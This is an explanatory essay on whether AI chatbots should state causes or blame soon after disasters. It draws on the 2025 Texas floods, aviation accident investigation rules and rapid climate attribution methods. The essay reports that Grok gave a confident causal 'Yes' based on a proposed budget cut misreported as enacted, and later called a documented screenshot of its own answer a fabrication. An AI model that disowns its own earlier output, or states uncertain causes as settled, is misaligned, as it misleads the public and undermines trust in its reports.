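# Should AI systems say who or what caused a disaster that has just happened?

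## What people ask after a disaster, and what "cause" means

After a flood, a plane crash or a blackout, people want to know what caused it and whose fault it was. Many now ask an AI chatbot, which replies at once, usually months before any official inquiry reports. The reply may contain a causal claim, a statement that one thing brought about another or made it more likely or more severe. It may also contain blame, a judgment that a person or organization caused harm and acted wrongly in doing so. There is no settled view on how an AI system should respond to such questions while the evidence is still limited.

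The floods in central Texas in July 2025 are a well-documented case. Before dawn on July 4, after hours of extreme rain, the Guadalupe River rose to more than 37 feet at Hunt, a small community in Kerr County. At least 135 people died across the region, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). The dead included 25 campers, two counselors and the co-executive director of Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

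An argument about the federal government began almost immediately. Earlier that year the Trump administration had cut jobs at the National Weather Service and its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk had led, had pushed for the cuts. Former officials had warned for months that the cuts could endanger lives, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Democrats were already linking the cuts to the deaths.

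### What the chatbots answered

Latin Times' *Grok Says 'Trump's NOAA Cuts' Which Were 'Pushed by Musk's* (2025) reports that a post on the social network X demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether two dozen girls had died "in part because Trump gutted NOAA and the National Weather Service." Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, answered "Yes" and cited impaired forecasts. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Robot Blames Trump and Its Own Creator for Texas Flooding* reproduces another reply, ending "Facts over feelings," in which Grok said the cuts had reduced funding by 30% and staff by 17%, led to a 50% underestimate of the rainfall and delayed the alerts.

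After users objected, a new Grok post called the screenshot of the first answer a fabrication, though news outlets had documented the original. It also stated, correctly, that no evidence yet tied the cuts directly to deaths. Its claim that an investigation was under way was doubtful, because requests to the Commerce Department's inspector general, Congress's usual watchdog for such matters, did not go out until July 7.

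On July 9, OpenAI's ChatGPT answered a similar question, whether the staffing cuts had led to the deaths, with an unqualified "no," citing the fact-checking site PolitiFact and the Associated Press. The wording differs slightly, since "in part because" refers to one factor among several, while "led to" can mean anything from a small contribution to the whole explanation. Even so, both replies were confident, and a reader who saw them that week would have gotten opposite answers.

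PolitiFact had checked a narrower claim the day before. *Texas floods fact-check* (Sherman, Moore and Jacobson, 2025) rated "Mostly False" a claim that Trump had "defunded" the two agencies. It reported that the weather service had lost about 600 people, which its employees' union put at 17% of staff. A budget cut of about 28% across NOAA was only a proposal, which Congress had not voted on, and the same proposal would have raised the weather service's own budget by 6.7%. Grok seems to have taken its 30% from the proposed cut and reported it as already made. But the job losses could have done harm even if nobody had defunded the agencies, so if ChatGPT based its "no" on this article, the article was not enough to support it.

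### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is that the post on X rolled several questions together, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

What physically happened is the easiest question to settle, because gauges and radar supply most of the answer within days. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2025) describes a slow-moving storm that drew moisture from the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry and dropped roughly 5 to 10 inches of rain on parts of Kerr County in three to six hours. Weatherzone reports a peak rate of 5.22 inches an hour at a gauge near Hunt, and a three-hour total that analysts estimated was a 1-in-1000-year event.

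A condition can make a flood more likely or worse by a little or a lot. Here, the hills are steep, the soil absorbs little, and drought had hardened the ground. Warmer air also holds about 7% more moisture for each degree Celsius. Within days, ClimaMeter, a research group that studies weather extremes, estimated that conditions like those behind the storm are now up to 7% wetter than in the past. The group reported low confidence in this estimate because so few past storms resemble this one. Other attribution studies give their result as a probability ratio, which is the chance of an event in today's climate divided by its chance in a climate without human-caused warming.

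People also ask which human decisions mattered, and the possible answers span years. Carbon Brief notes that Kerr County officials turned down an outdoor flood-warning system in 2017 because of its cost. In 2025, federal managers offered forecasters incentives to leave. The county's emergency coordinator had no delegate on watch that night, and Camp Mystic had no written plan for evacuating its cabins. Saying that any of these mattered is a causal claim and needs causal evidence.

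Who deserves blame depends on all of this and also on a moral standard. The Dispatch quotes a commentator who wrote that he had no difficulty saying Trump and Musk "caused some of the 50+ flood deaths". His reason was that people had told them the cuts would kill, and they went ahead. If true, that bears on whether they acted wrongly, but it doesn't show that the cuts changed what happened on the Guadalupe. People tend to settle on a single cause after a disaster, so they can easily miss when someone treats evidence of fault as evidence of cause.

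### The terms, with examples from the flood

A **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the suspected cause. The Texas committees found that at around 3 a.m. about an inch of water covered the road by the cabins at Camp Mystic, and that every camper would have had "ample time" to reach higher ground if staff had told them all to leave on foot then or earlier. The committees also published building elevations and walking distances, the kind of evidence a counterfactual needs.

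Nobody can observe what would have happened if conditions had been different, so people compare one disaster with another. Floods struck the Texas Hill Country in July 2025 and again in July 2026, when they killed far fewer people. Between the two, according to Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country*, the state approved $50 million for warning systems and other disaster infrastructure, and tightened the rules for camps. The floods themselves also differed. Greg Waller, a weather service hydrologist, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that in 2025 "it all came down at once", whereas the 2026 flood was spread out. Because both the hazard and the preparation changed, the lower death toll does not measure the effect of either.

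A **necessary cause** is one without which the outcome would not have happened. The river's rise was necessary for these deaths. A **sufficient cause** is enough on its own to produce the outcome, and the river's rise was not sufficient. In 1932 the river reached 36.6 feet at Hunt, within a foot of the 2025 peak, and washed away at least three of Camp Mystic's cabins, but the director sent the girls up a nearby hill. It was lunchtime, which must have made that easier.

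Most things people call causes of a disaster are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They are **contributing factors**, which made the event or its harm more likely or worse without being its only cause. The camp's written plan told campers to shelter in place and await instructions. Girls in four cabins did so until the water was too deep to walk through. Most of the camp's dead were from three of those cabins, while everyone in the fourth survived, floating on mattresses up into its vaulted ceiling.

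**Blame** requires a wrong as well as a cause. The county's emergency coordinator was ill and asleep as the flood came. Being ill is not a wrong, but leaving nobody else on watch might be. Deciding that takes a judgment about duty, which river gauge data cannot settle. Michael Massengale, an investigator for the committees, made such a judgment about the camp. *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report* (Nogueras Ramos, 2026) quotes him calling the failure to give staff any evacuation duties "a fatal error".

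**Legal liability** is narrower still. It is a court's conclusion that someone must pay damages or face punishment under a particular law. Texas already required camps to have written procedures for evacuating each occupied building. Camp Mystic had no procedures that met this requirement, yet it held a license and had passed its state inspections. The courts have to decide what that means for the pending lawsuits, and the committees wrote that it was not their purpose to "definitively resolve" the question.

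### Following the claim link by link

"The cuts caused the deaths" compresses a chain. The cuts have to have left posts empty, the empty posts have to have worsened the forecast, the worse forecast has to have delayed or weakened the warning, the poor warning has to have prevented an evacuation, and the failed evacuation has to have cost lives. Long chains are fragile even when each step looks plausible. If every one of those five links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. (The 80% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these.)

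The best source of personnel data on whether the cuts caused the vacancies is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). Six of the 27 posts at the forecast office responsible for Kerr County were vacant. Three had been vacant since 2023 or 2024, and the other three opened in May 2025, when staff took the administration's incentives to leave. The cuts therefore account directly for three of the six vacancies. They may account for more, because a federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 could have kept the older posts empty, or for fewer, if some of the staff who left in May would have retired soon anyway.

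Testing the next link, from vacancies to forecast, requires comparing the forecast with what a fully staffed office would have produced. The inspector general's staff did not attempt this comparison. They relied on interviews, in which forecasters maintained that the vacancies had not affected their work. The office had extended two shifts into the night, and the two lead meteorologists on duty from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. both testified that two people had been enough. The forecasters were assessing their own performance, so their statements deserve somewhat less weight.

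Outside opinion is similar, though. Komar and Dirks, fact-checkers at the news-rating company NewsGuard, cite independent experts who judged the forecasts as accurate as the available data allowed. Stronger evidence comes from Tom Fahy, legislative director of the weather service employees' union, who had good reason to find damage from the cuts. Scientific American's *Flood Forecasts Could Worsen as Trump’s NWS Cuts Take Hold* (2025) reports that he saw no problems from the Texas vacancies during the flood. The forecast did understate the rain. Carbon Brief cites a report that the service predicted 1 to 3 inches where 10 to 15 fell. Grok's answer relied on an underestimate, but a fully staffed office can also forecast too little rain.

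For the warning, what matters is who received it and when, and the answer changes within ten miles. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General gives these times for the night:

| Time, July 3–4 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:18 p.m. | Flood watch covers Kerr County |
| 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning goes to phones in the Hunt area |
| about 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Hunt, 106 minutes after the warning |
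| 3:33 a.m. | River flood warning for Kerrville, of a type that does not go to phones |
| 4:03 a.m. | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area |
| 5:34 a.m. | Flash flood emergency goes to phones in Kerrville |
| about 6:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville, 26 minutes after that alert |

The weather service's goal is 65 minutes of notice. NOAA objected that the goal is an average over many floods, so it can't be met or missed in a single event. The inspector general's staff replied that an average hides how little notice some residents had. Either way, part of Kerrville's short notice came from the design of the alert system, which had nothing to do with staffing at the office.

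Cuts could also have led to deaths without affecting the forecast. One of the posts that became vacant in May was that of the warning coordination meteorologist, who prepares local officials for emergencies. On the night of the flood, forecasters began phoning the county at about 3:38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency coordinator at 6:19. A meteorologist in that post might have pressed the county beforehand to name a deputy, although colleagues had taken over the duties and nobody at the weather service could have woken a sick official. Testing this would require comparing records of contact with the county before and after May, preferably alongside those of similar counties. The inspector general's review contains no such comparison. Most of the fact-checkers' evidence was that the forecast was good, which does not bear on this possibility.

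To establish the link from warning to evacuation, investigators have to reconstruct what people did with the information they had, as the committees did for Camp Mystic. The co-executive director was awake and monitoring the weather. At about 1:45 a.m., half an hour after the flash flood warning, he woke his son to help secure boats and equipment. At about 2:30 teenage counselors ran through the storm to report water in their cabins, and the two men told them to put down towels. The evacuation by vehicle began only after 3 a.m., and nobody used the public address system. The final link, from failed evacuation to deaths, depends on the committees' finding that the girls could have walked to safety, which doesn't apply to people who died in houses and trailer parks elsewhere along the river.

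The evidence from 2026 counts against Grok's "Yes" for the girls the post on X asked about, because the camp had a warning well before the water came and had time to act on it. ChatGPT's "no" has held up better, but nobody had the evidence to be that sure on July 9, 2025, and the coordination question is still open.

The inquiries did not end the political argument. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026) that the inspector general's report "confirmed what we feared". The report confirmed the vacancies, but his further point, that unfilled posts put lives at greater risk, is a claim about future storms and could be true even if the cuts made no difference in this one. The White House had understated the problem when its press secretary wrongly described the offices as fully staffed.

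### Four ways to answer

On the first weekend almost none of this evidence existed, and a chatbot could have met the question in four ways:

- **Wait for investigators:** give the confirmed facts and leave the cause to the people with access to records and witnesses.
- **Give a rapid estimate:** state how likely it is that a factor contributed, with the uncertainty attached, as some climate scientists do within days of extreme weather.
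- **Name the responsible decisions:** point to the choices that left people exposed, such as the county's refusal of a warning system, while the public is still paying attention.
- **Report the dispute:** set out who blames what and on what evidence, without taking a side.

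## The case for waiting: how accident investigators establish a cause

The case for waiting for investigators is strongest after a plane crash. Nearly every country has agreed to the same rules for investigating crashes, and trained investigators have access to the wreckage and recordings and publish their reasoning. If a chatbot shouldn't wait for their findings, it probably shouldn't wait after other kinds of disaster either.

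*Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024) sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, first adopted the annex in 1951. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". ICAO defines a cause as any action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. Identifying a cause does not imply fault, so even a finished investigation can leave the question of blame open.

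### From the wreckage to the final report

The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. Its officials must guard the wreckage and photograph any evidence that might disappear. The countries that registered, designed and built the plane, and the airline's home country, can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and see all the relevant evidence. In the United States, work at the crash site typically lasts four to ten days, according to *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), a guide from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for companies involved in an accident.

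Investigators also read the two flight recorders as soon as they can. One records data on the plane's movements and systems, and the other records sound in the cockpit. ICAO recommends that a single laboratory read both, because each recording helps to check and time the other. Reading them early can also help the team on site decide what to look for before leaving.

Flight recorder data can show what happened to an aircraft before investigators know why. In January 2023 a Yeti Airlines turboprop crashed in Nepal, killing 72 people. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) reported that, within weeks, investigators had announced that the propellers of both engines had gone into feather, meaning that the blades had turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. An engine failure, a control malfunction, or a pilot moving the wrong levers could have caused this. The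 final report, released that December, concluded that a pilot had most probably moved the levers by mistake.

The preliminary report is due within 30 days. It gives data from the early stages of the investigation, and governments have long been free to keep it confidential, as ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. For accidents that attract heightened public attention, the 2024 edition of Annex 13 recommends that investigators release relevant facts within days and publish a written preliminary report within the 30 days, partly to keep the information in circulation as accurate as possible. Governments can disregard this recommendation without breaching the annex, but it shows that even the people most committed to waiting support releasing some facts early.

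A preliminary report normally contains no analysis. If it doesn't mention maintenance, for example, investigators may just not have finished reading the maintenance records. Readers still tend to take the facts in it as a verdict, as many did with the 2025 preliminary report on Air India 171.

The next stage is slow. Investigators test components, run simulations, examine the crew's medical history and look into the companies and regulators involved. The evidence is often vague or contradictory, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), and investigators reviewing it may find that they need to collect more. They then draw up hypotheses and weigh the evidence for and against each one.

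The lead country sends a confidential draft of its report to the other countries involved, which normally have 30 days to comment and can get 60. If the investigators don't accept a comment, the country that made it can have it attached to the final report. The final report should be public within twelve months "if possible". If it isn't, the investigators have to publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. They also have to reopen the case if significant new evidence turns up, even after the final report is out.

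### How the NTSB gets to a probable cause

The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to cover every kind of expertise, so it relies on a "party system" in which the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and others lend technical experts to the investigation. These organizations have a lot to lose, and the NTSB deals with that danger by splitting the work in two.

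Parties help to gather facts by joining groups on subjects such as engines or weather. Each group's chairman writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, NTSB staff then do the analysis and write the draft without the parties. A party can submit its own proposed cause, but only in the public docket, where its rivals can read it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), no party representative may hold a legal position or represent insurers or claimants, and other government agencies have no part in determining the probable cause.

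The draft goes to the NTSB's board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They discuss it in a public meeting and decide by majority vote, and a member who disagrees can file a dissent. The analysis typically also covers factors that did not contribute to the accident. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the analysis of the 2025 midair collision over Washington. It begins by ruling out the weather, crew fatigue and mechanical failure, among other things.

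While this goes on, only the NTSB releases information about the investigation. Parties may still talk about themselves, and the guide for their press officers has long lists of what is acceptable. The rule of thumb is that a company can say whatever it could have said the day before the accident. These are some of the examples:

| Subject | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | When the company bought it and last inspected it | That it had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident |
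| The crew | How long they had been on duty | Whether their training played a part |
| The conditions | That it was raining | What role the rain might have played |
| The equipment | How many are in service | That it had no detrimental role |

The rule excludes denials as well as accusations. "It was raining" is a fact, but "the rain didn't matter" is a causal claim and needs as much evidence as "the rain mattered". ChatGPT's "no" about the Texas flood would have broken the rule, and so would Grok's "Yes". A chatbot following the rule could still have corrected Grok's figures, because the size of a budget cut is a fact that anyone could have looked up that weekend.

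Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB board report, which contains the board's conclusions, may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages. The statute does not bar the investigators' factual reports, as eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* confirms. Courts enforce this distinction. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case involving a helicopter company in which the judge threw out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

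The ban lowers the stakes for the parties. If the probable cause determined who paid, an airline's engineers would have a strong reason to slant the facts they were helping to collect. So a chatbot shouldn't present a probable cause as proof of liability, even years after the accident.

### The Australian standard of proof

The NTSB attaches no number to the word "probable", but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) defines "probably" as a likelihood of 66% or more. The ATSB reports contributing factors. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, or without which another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The ATSB took its likelihood scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

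Investigators test whether a suspected cause existed and then whether it influenced the outcome. If they suspect that a pilot was tired, they first check whether he was, using rosters and evidence of when he slept. Then they ask whether a rested pilot would probably have avoided the crash. People who explain a disaster early often point to something real, such as the vacancies at the Texas forecast office, without testing whether it influenced the outcome.

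Investigators list each item of evidence in a table, along with its strengths and weaknesses and whether it supports or opposes the proposed finding. They have to include all the evidence against the finding, and they treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is sufficient. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* sets out this method and the objections to it.

To meet a 66% standard, a worn part would have to roughly triple the chance of a crash. If it only doubled the chance, about half of the crashes among planes with that part would have happened anyway, so the probability that the part caused any one of them would be only about 50%. The ATSB also doesn't accept general rates on their own. In its example, one manufacturing fault causes 51% of failures in an engine type, but investigators would still need evidence from the particular engine to conclude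 that the fault caused the next failure. An AI system working from background knowledge and news reports has mostly general rates.

Civil courts and coroners in Australia need only a probability above 50%, as Flight Safety Foundation (2008) notes. The ATSB sets a higher bar for factors close to the accident, but its test is weaker for factors further back, because they can qualify by contributing to another factor. If each of two links has a 66% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is about 44%. A management decision three or four steps from the crash could therefore be listed as a contributing factor even though it probably made no difference to whether the plane crashed. The ATSB warns that its contributing factors are not causes in the legal sense. A chatbot would overstate the finding if it reported a distant factor as "the airline's budget caused the crash".

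When there isn't enough evidence that a factor influenced an accident, the ATSB can still report it as an "other factor that increased risk". This can mean that the factor probably didn't contribute or that investigators couldn't tell whether it did. The category is useful to anyone answering questions early, since most causes suspected in the first week belong in it.

The two agencies also report their conclusions to the public differently. A probable cause is short and easy to quote, but it can make a crash with many causes look as though it had only one. *Safety in the Skies*, a review by the research organization RAND, urged the NTSB to adopt "a more expansive statement of causation". ICAO allows countries to list causes, contributing factors or both.

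### Why investigators hold back

The simplest reason for a chatbot to wait is that it doesn't have the evidence. NTSB investigators can issue subpoenas, enter property and take possession of wreckage, and they alone decide who tests it and how. A chatbot has only public information, and the first information to come out is a skewed sample. Air traffic radio can be on the internet within minutes, but the relevant parts of the cockpit transcript usually come out months later, and the NTSB never releases the cockpit audio.

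Leaks are not a reliable way to learn the cause early. EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 bound from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on October 31, 1999, killing all 217 people aboard. Within three weeks, American news reports were quoting the relief first officer as saying that he had made his decision. Those words were not on the recording. He had repeatedly said an Arabic phrase that translates as "I rely on God". It is a common expression, and investigators had to work out what he meant by it.

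Published theories can also change what witnesses remember. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". The film showed no broken glass. Watching a film in a classroom is very different from witnessing a plane crash, and nobody has measured how a chatbot's answer affects a witness, but the worry is still reasonable. If many witnesses have read the same explanation before they give a statement, their agreement is weaker evidence because their accounts are no longer independent.

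The reason investigators stress most is candor. They depend on pilots, mechanics and controllers to describe their own mistakes, and people are less likely to do so if what they say will be used in a prosecution or disciplinary hearing. ICAO restricts the use of cockpit recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions for purposes other than the investigation, saying that disclosure is likely to make people reluctant to cooperate in future. The ATSB likewise says it avoids judging individuals so that it can get as much information as possible.

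This is plausible, and it comes from people who conduct these interviews for a living, but it is their professional judgment, and they don't estimate the size of the effect. ICAO also lets a national authority release protected records if the benefit outweighs the harm to present and future investigations. The authority must consider, among other things, whether the records point to gross negligence or a crime.

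The candor argument is also weaker for chatbots than for investigators. A mechanic fears the people who can fire or charge him, and a chatbot can do neither. Its indirect effect is more worrying. If an AI system tells a large audience that a named mechanic caused a crash, employers and prosecutors may come under pressure to act, and other mechanics will notice and may tell investigators less. This is a good reason not to name individuals early, but a much weaker reason to stay quiet about, say, a design flaw in a valve.

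### Objections, and what the defenders can say

The reports come too late. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for a final report, but people ask their questions on the first day. By the time the report comes out, most of the audience has gone and legislators may already have acted. Silence also does harm, because rumors spread in the meantime.

Defenders can answer that prevention doesn't have to wait for the probable cause. Under Annex 13, investigators must recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, and the NTSB can do the same. If a faulty part might bring down another plane next week, investigators can warn airlines long before the NTSB votes on the cause. I'd expect a chatbot that followed the investigation to pass on such warnings at once, along with the facts that investigators release in the first days. This answers much of the objection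 for crashes, but less of it for political questions, where voters may have to judge a policy before the report arrives.

**The investigators may not be independent.** ICAO requires them to be, but its rules also cover cases where a government doesn't investigate or doesn't publish its findings. Another country involved can then ask to take over, and if it gets no reply within 30 days, it should proceed with the information it has. It still has no right of access to the wreckage.

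Those rules can't fix what went wrong after Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 crashed near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing 176 people. Iran led the investigation because the plane had crashed there, although its own military had shot the plane down. On January 9, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence indicated an Iranian missile had hit the plane. Iranian officials denied this until January 11. A chatbot that accepted only the lead investigator's account would have withheld the correct explanation or, worse, repeated a false denial.

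A defender of waiting can reply that waiting for evidence is different from trusting whoever controls it. On this view, a sensible chatbot would have reported Trudeau's statement, the basis for it, and Iran's denial. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for waiting, because the chatbot would be describing a dispute rather than only waiting for an official finding.

**Often no investigator is required to establish the cause.** The NTSB covers transportation, and if a crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or the police take the lead. A flood, a heat wave or a wildfire may lead to a legislative inquiry, an audit, several lawsuits or nothing at all, and none of these has to address the causal question the public is asking. For example, the inspector general has still not settled whether vacancies worsened the Texas forecast.

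Defenders of waiting have no good reply to this objection that I can see, except that weak evidence doesn't get stronger because nobody is investigating. When nobody is investigating a question, a chatbot can usefully say so, but it can't honestly tell people to expect an answer.

**Official bodies can disagree.** EgyptAir 990 crashed in international waters, so under Annex 13 the investigation belonged to Egypt, where the plane was registered, and Egypt delegated it to the NTSB. Both had the same recorder data. The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the nose went down. The captain came back and asked what was happening. Someone cut off the fuel to the engines, and the two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches a plane up or down, moved in opposite directions.

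In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's "flight control inputs" but said it had not determined the reason for them. Egypt's civil aviation authority disagreed, maintaining that he had not dived the plane deliberately. It argued for a mechanical failure in the elevator controls, citing damaged parts from the right side of the tail. Both countries had a stake in the finding, since the Egyptian state owned EgyptAir and the plane's manufacturer, Boeing, is American.

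The NTSB has the stronger case. Its staff tested the possible elevator failures against the recorded data and found none that matched, and a failed elevator doesn't explain why someone shut off the fuel. But a chatbot that had promised to give the cause once investigators had reported would have needed a way to choose between two official answers.

Defenders of waiting still see this as a partial success. In the first days, people were asking about bombs, missiles and an engine fault. Two and a half years later, the remaining dispute was whether a pilot or a mechanical failure had moved the elevators, and anyone could read the evidence on both sides. Even the NTSB did not conclude that the pilot had meant to kill everyone on board, as many people had inferred from the leaks.

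## The case for a rapid estimate: how extreme event attribution works

Extreme event attribution is the science of estimating how human-caused warming changed the likelihood or intensity of a particular weather event. It can sometimes produce an answer within days because, for an event such as a heatwave, most of the evidence exists before the heat arrives. Weather stations have kept records for decades, and climate modelers have already simulated the climate with and without human emissions, so scientists mostly need to add this week's temperatures. Accident investigators have to wait mainly because their evidence is in the wreckage, which only they can examine.

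The case for answering that fast is that people will settle on an explanation whether or not scientists offer one. *How to Provide Useful Attribution Statements*, a paper on a European pilot project, observes that the public always asks about climate change right after extreme weather and expects national weather services to reply. Clair Barnes is a statistician with World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international group that specializes in rapid studies. She told Sabillo, of the news site Mongabay, that studies going through ordinary peer review used to come out after everyone had forgotten the event or made up their minds. A quick study can also find that climate change was not to blame. If a flood was bad because nobody maintained the drains, it helps to say so while officials are still blaming the weather.

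WWA's scientists care what their rapid studies find, so they need a safeguard against bias. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, which describes their work, lists three uses for these studies: answering the public, informing how a place adapts afterward, and making climate change feel more immediate, which increases support for cutting emissions. People who hope for that last effect have a reason to prefer one answer. Their best safeguard is a method they published before the event, including the conditions under which they will give no answer. It leaves them much less room to adjust the analysis until they like the result. Outsiders can also check whether they followed it, but have no published method to check against when a chatbot makes up a plausible percentage.

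Hurricane Florence shows how a new method can go wrong. In September 2018, before the storm reached North Carolina, researchers published an estimate of how climate change was affecting it, the first such estimate made from a forecast. According to Tandon's *Q&A* for Carbon Brief (2024), the same researchers later reviewed their work and found the estimate well off, because faults in their simulations of a world without climate change had exaggerated the effect of climate change.

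### How the field began

In January 2003, the River Thames was about 30 centimeters from the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist in Oxford. He had just heard a weather service representative say on the radio that global warming might make such floods more frequent, but that it was impossible to attribute this flood to past emissions. In a commentary for the journal *Nature*, Allen asked whether such attribution was impossible in principle or only with what was known at the time.

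A deadly heatwave struck Europe that summer. In 2004 Peter Stott, Allen and a third colleague published the first formal attribution study of a single event. They chose a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average summer temperature, which Europe had not exceeded on record before 2003. Then they used a climate model to compare the chance of exceeding it in the climate of 2003 with the chance in a climate without human influence. They concluded that human influence had "very likely" at least doubled the risk. Stott told Tandon that scientists still use the same basic approach with newer models.

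The study appeared in the year after the heatwave, which was quick for a journal. WWA's founders set up the group in 2015 to work faster. It applies a peer-reviewed method to each new event and publishes the results on its own website within days or weeks. Journal papers often follow. A chatbot should be careful with the phrase "using peer-reviewed methods", because a rapid study described this way has usually not been peer reviewed itself. By January 2026 the group had completed 120 studies, according to Imperial College's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely* (2026).

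### The protocol

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, set out WWA's method in eight steps.

The first step is to choose an event based on how much harm it did, never on the expected answer. Partners at the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre monitor disaster alerts, and the team meets weekly to pick from the events they flag. The criteria include the share of a population affected as well as the absolute number, so that disasters in small countries can qualify. The team may also choose an event because of heavy media coverage, which weakens the rule somewhat. Even a neutral rule would leave a bias, because events that warming has made rarer come up less often. Tandon reports that climate change made three-quarters of the extremes in published attribution studies more likely or more intense, but that share can't be taken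 as an estimate for extreme weather in general.

Next, the team defines the event: which variable, over what area, for how long and in which season. For floods on the US Gulf Coast, scientists used the highest three-day rainfall. For the drought around Cape Town, they used the lowest three-year rainfall. These choices affect the result. Averaging temperature over a larger area smooths out local noise and so tends to increase the apparent effect of warming. Researchers can also make almost any event look extraordinary by limiting the definition to the place and time where it was worst. They have to define the event after seeing the weather, so a method fixed in advance constrains this step least. Philip and colleagues try to limit the problem by basing the definition on what did the harm or on how rare the weather was, and recording their reasons. In Europe, for example, many people who die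 in heatwaves are elderly and indoors, where the heat takes time to reach them, so a three-day average temperature may reflect the danger better than a single afternoon's.

The third step is to estimate how rare the event is and whether it is becoming less rare. The statisticians take the highest value from each year and fit a generalized extreme value distribution, a curve designed for maxima. It gives the chance that a year's maximum stays at or below a value x:

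P(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets where the curve sits, σ sets how widely it spreads, and ξ sets how quickly the chances fall away at the extreme end. For heat, the team lets the whole curve slide as the planet warms:

μ = μ₀ + αT

T is the global average temperature, smoothed over four years to remove the effect of El Niño, and α is how much local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. For rainfall, μ and σ both grow by the same percentage per degree, in line with the extra moisture that warmer air holds, so the curve stretches instead of sliding. Setting T to today's value gives the chance of exceeding the threshold now, and setting it to the value for the late 1800s gives the chance in a climate with little human-caused warming.

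The fit uses dozens of fairly hot years to draw conclusions about one extremely hot one, which assumes that the extreme year follows the same rules. To get an uncertainty range, the statisticians refit the curve about a thousand times to random resamples of the data. They also have to decide whether to include the event itself. Leaving it out discards information, but including it exaggerates the trend, since nobody would have done the study if the extreme hadn't happened. Philip and colleagues left the event out of their earlier analyses.

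A trend in the records may not be due to emissions alone, because irrigation, air pollution and changes in land use can also alter extremes. The fourth step is therefore to find climate models that can isolate the effect of emissions. Each model has to reproduce the seasons, geography and statistics of the extreme being studied. A model with a grid of 200 kilometers can't represent a tropical cyclone, for example. In a study of Indian heatwaves, the models showed strong warming on the hottest afternoons, while the observations showed none. The researchers rejected the models because they left out irrigation and probably understated the cooling effect of air pollution. If fewer than two models pass, the protocol rules out a firm attribution statement.

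The fifth step is to run the comparison in each accepted model. In a study of the rain that flooded northern Britain in December 2015, scientists found that a rainfall total now expected once in 5 years would have occurred about once in 10 years without climate change, with a range of 6 to 18 years.

In step six the team combines the observations with the models. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*, describe the procedure. They convert the ratios of chances to logarithms, then take an average in which the more precise source counts for more:

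combined = (w_obs × observed + w_mod × modeled) / (w_obs + w_mod), where each weight w is 1 divided by the variance

If the observations and the models flatly contradict each other, the researchers publish no combined figure. Otherwise they also calculate a simple average, because models can share a flaw and look more precise than they are. They then use expert judgment to decide which figure to trust and whether to report a best estimate, a range or only a lower bound.

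So part of the answer still depends on judgment and values. Otto and colleagues explain that they favor the weighted average partly because missing a real effect of climate change could give people a dangerous sense of security. Someone more worried about false accusations might accept a wider range and more inconclusive results. The calculation is at least public, so a critic can redo it with a different choice.

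The seventh step is a largely qualitative account of exposure and vulnerability, meaning who was in the affected area and how easily the event could harm them. The last step is wording the findings, and Philip and colleagues recommend having a template ready for each of four outcomes: more likely, less likely, no change, and unable to tell. They also advise publicizing all four with equal effort, since a group that announced only its positive findings would mislead people even if every finding was right.

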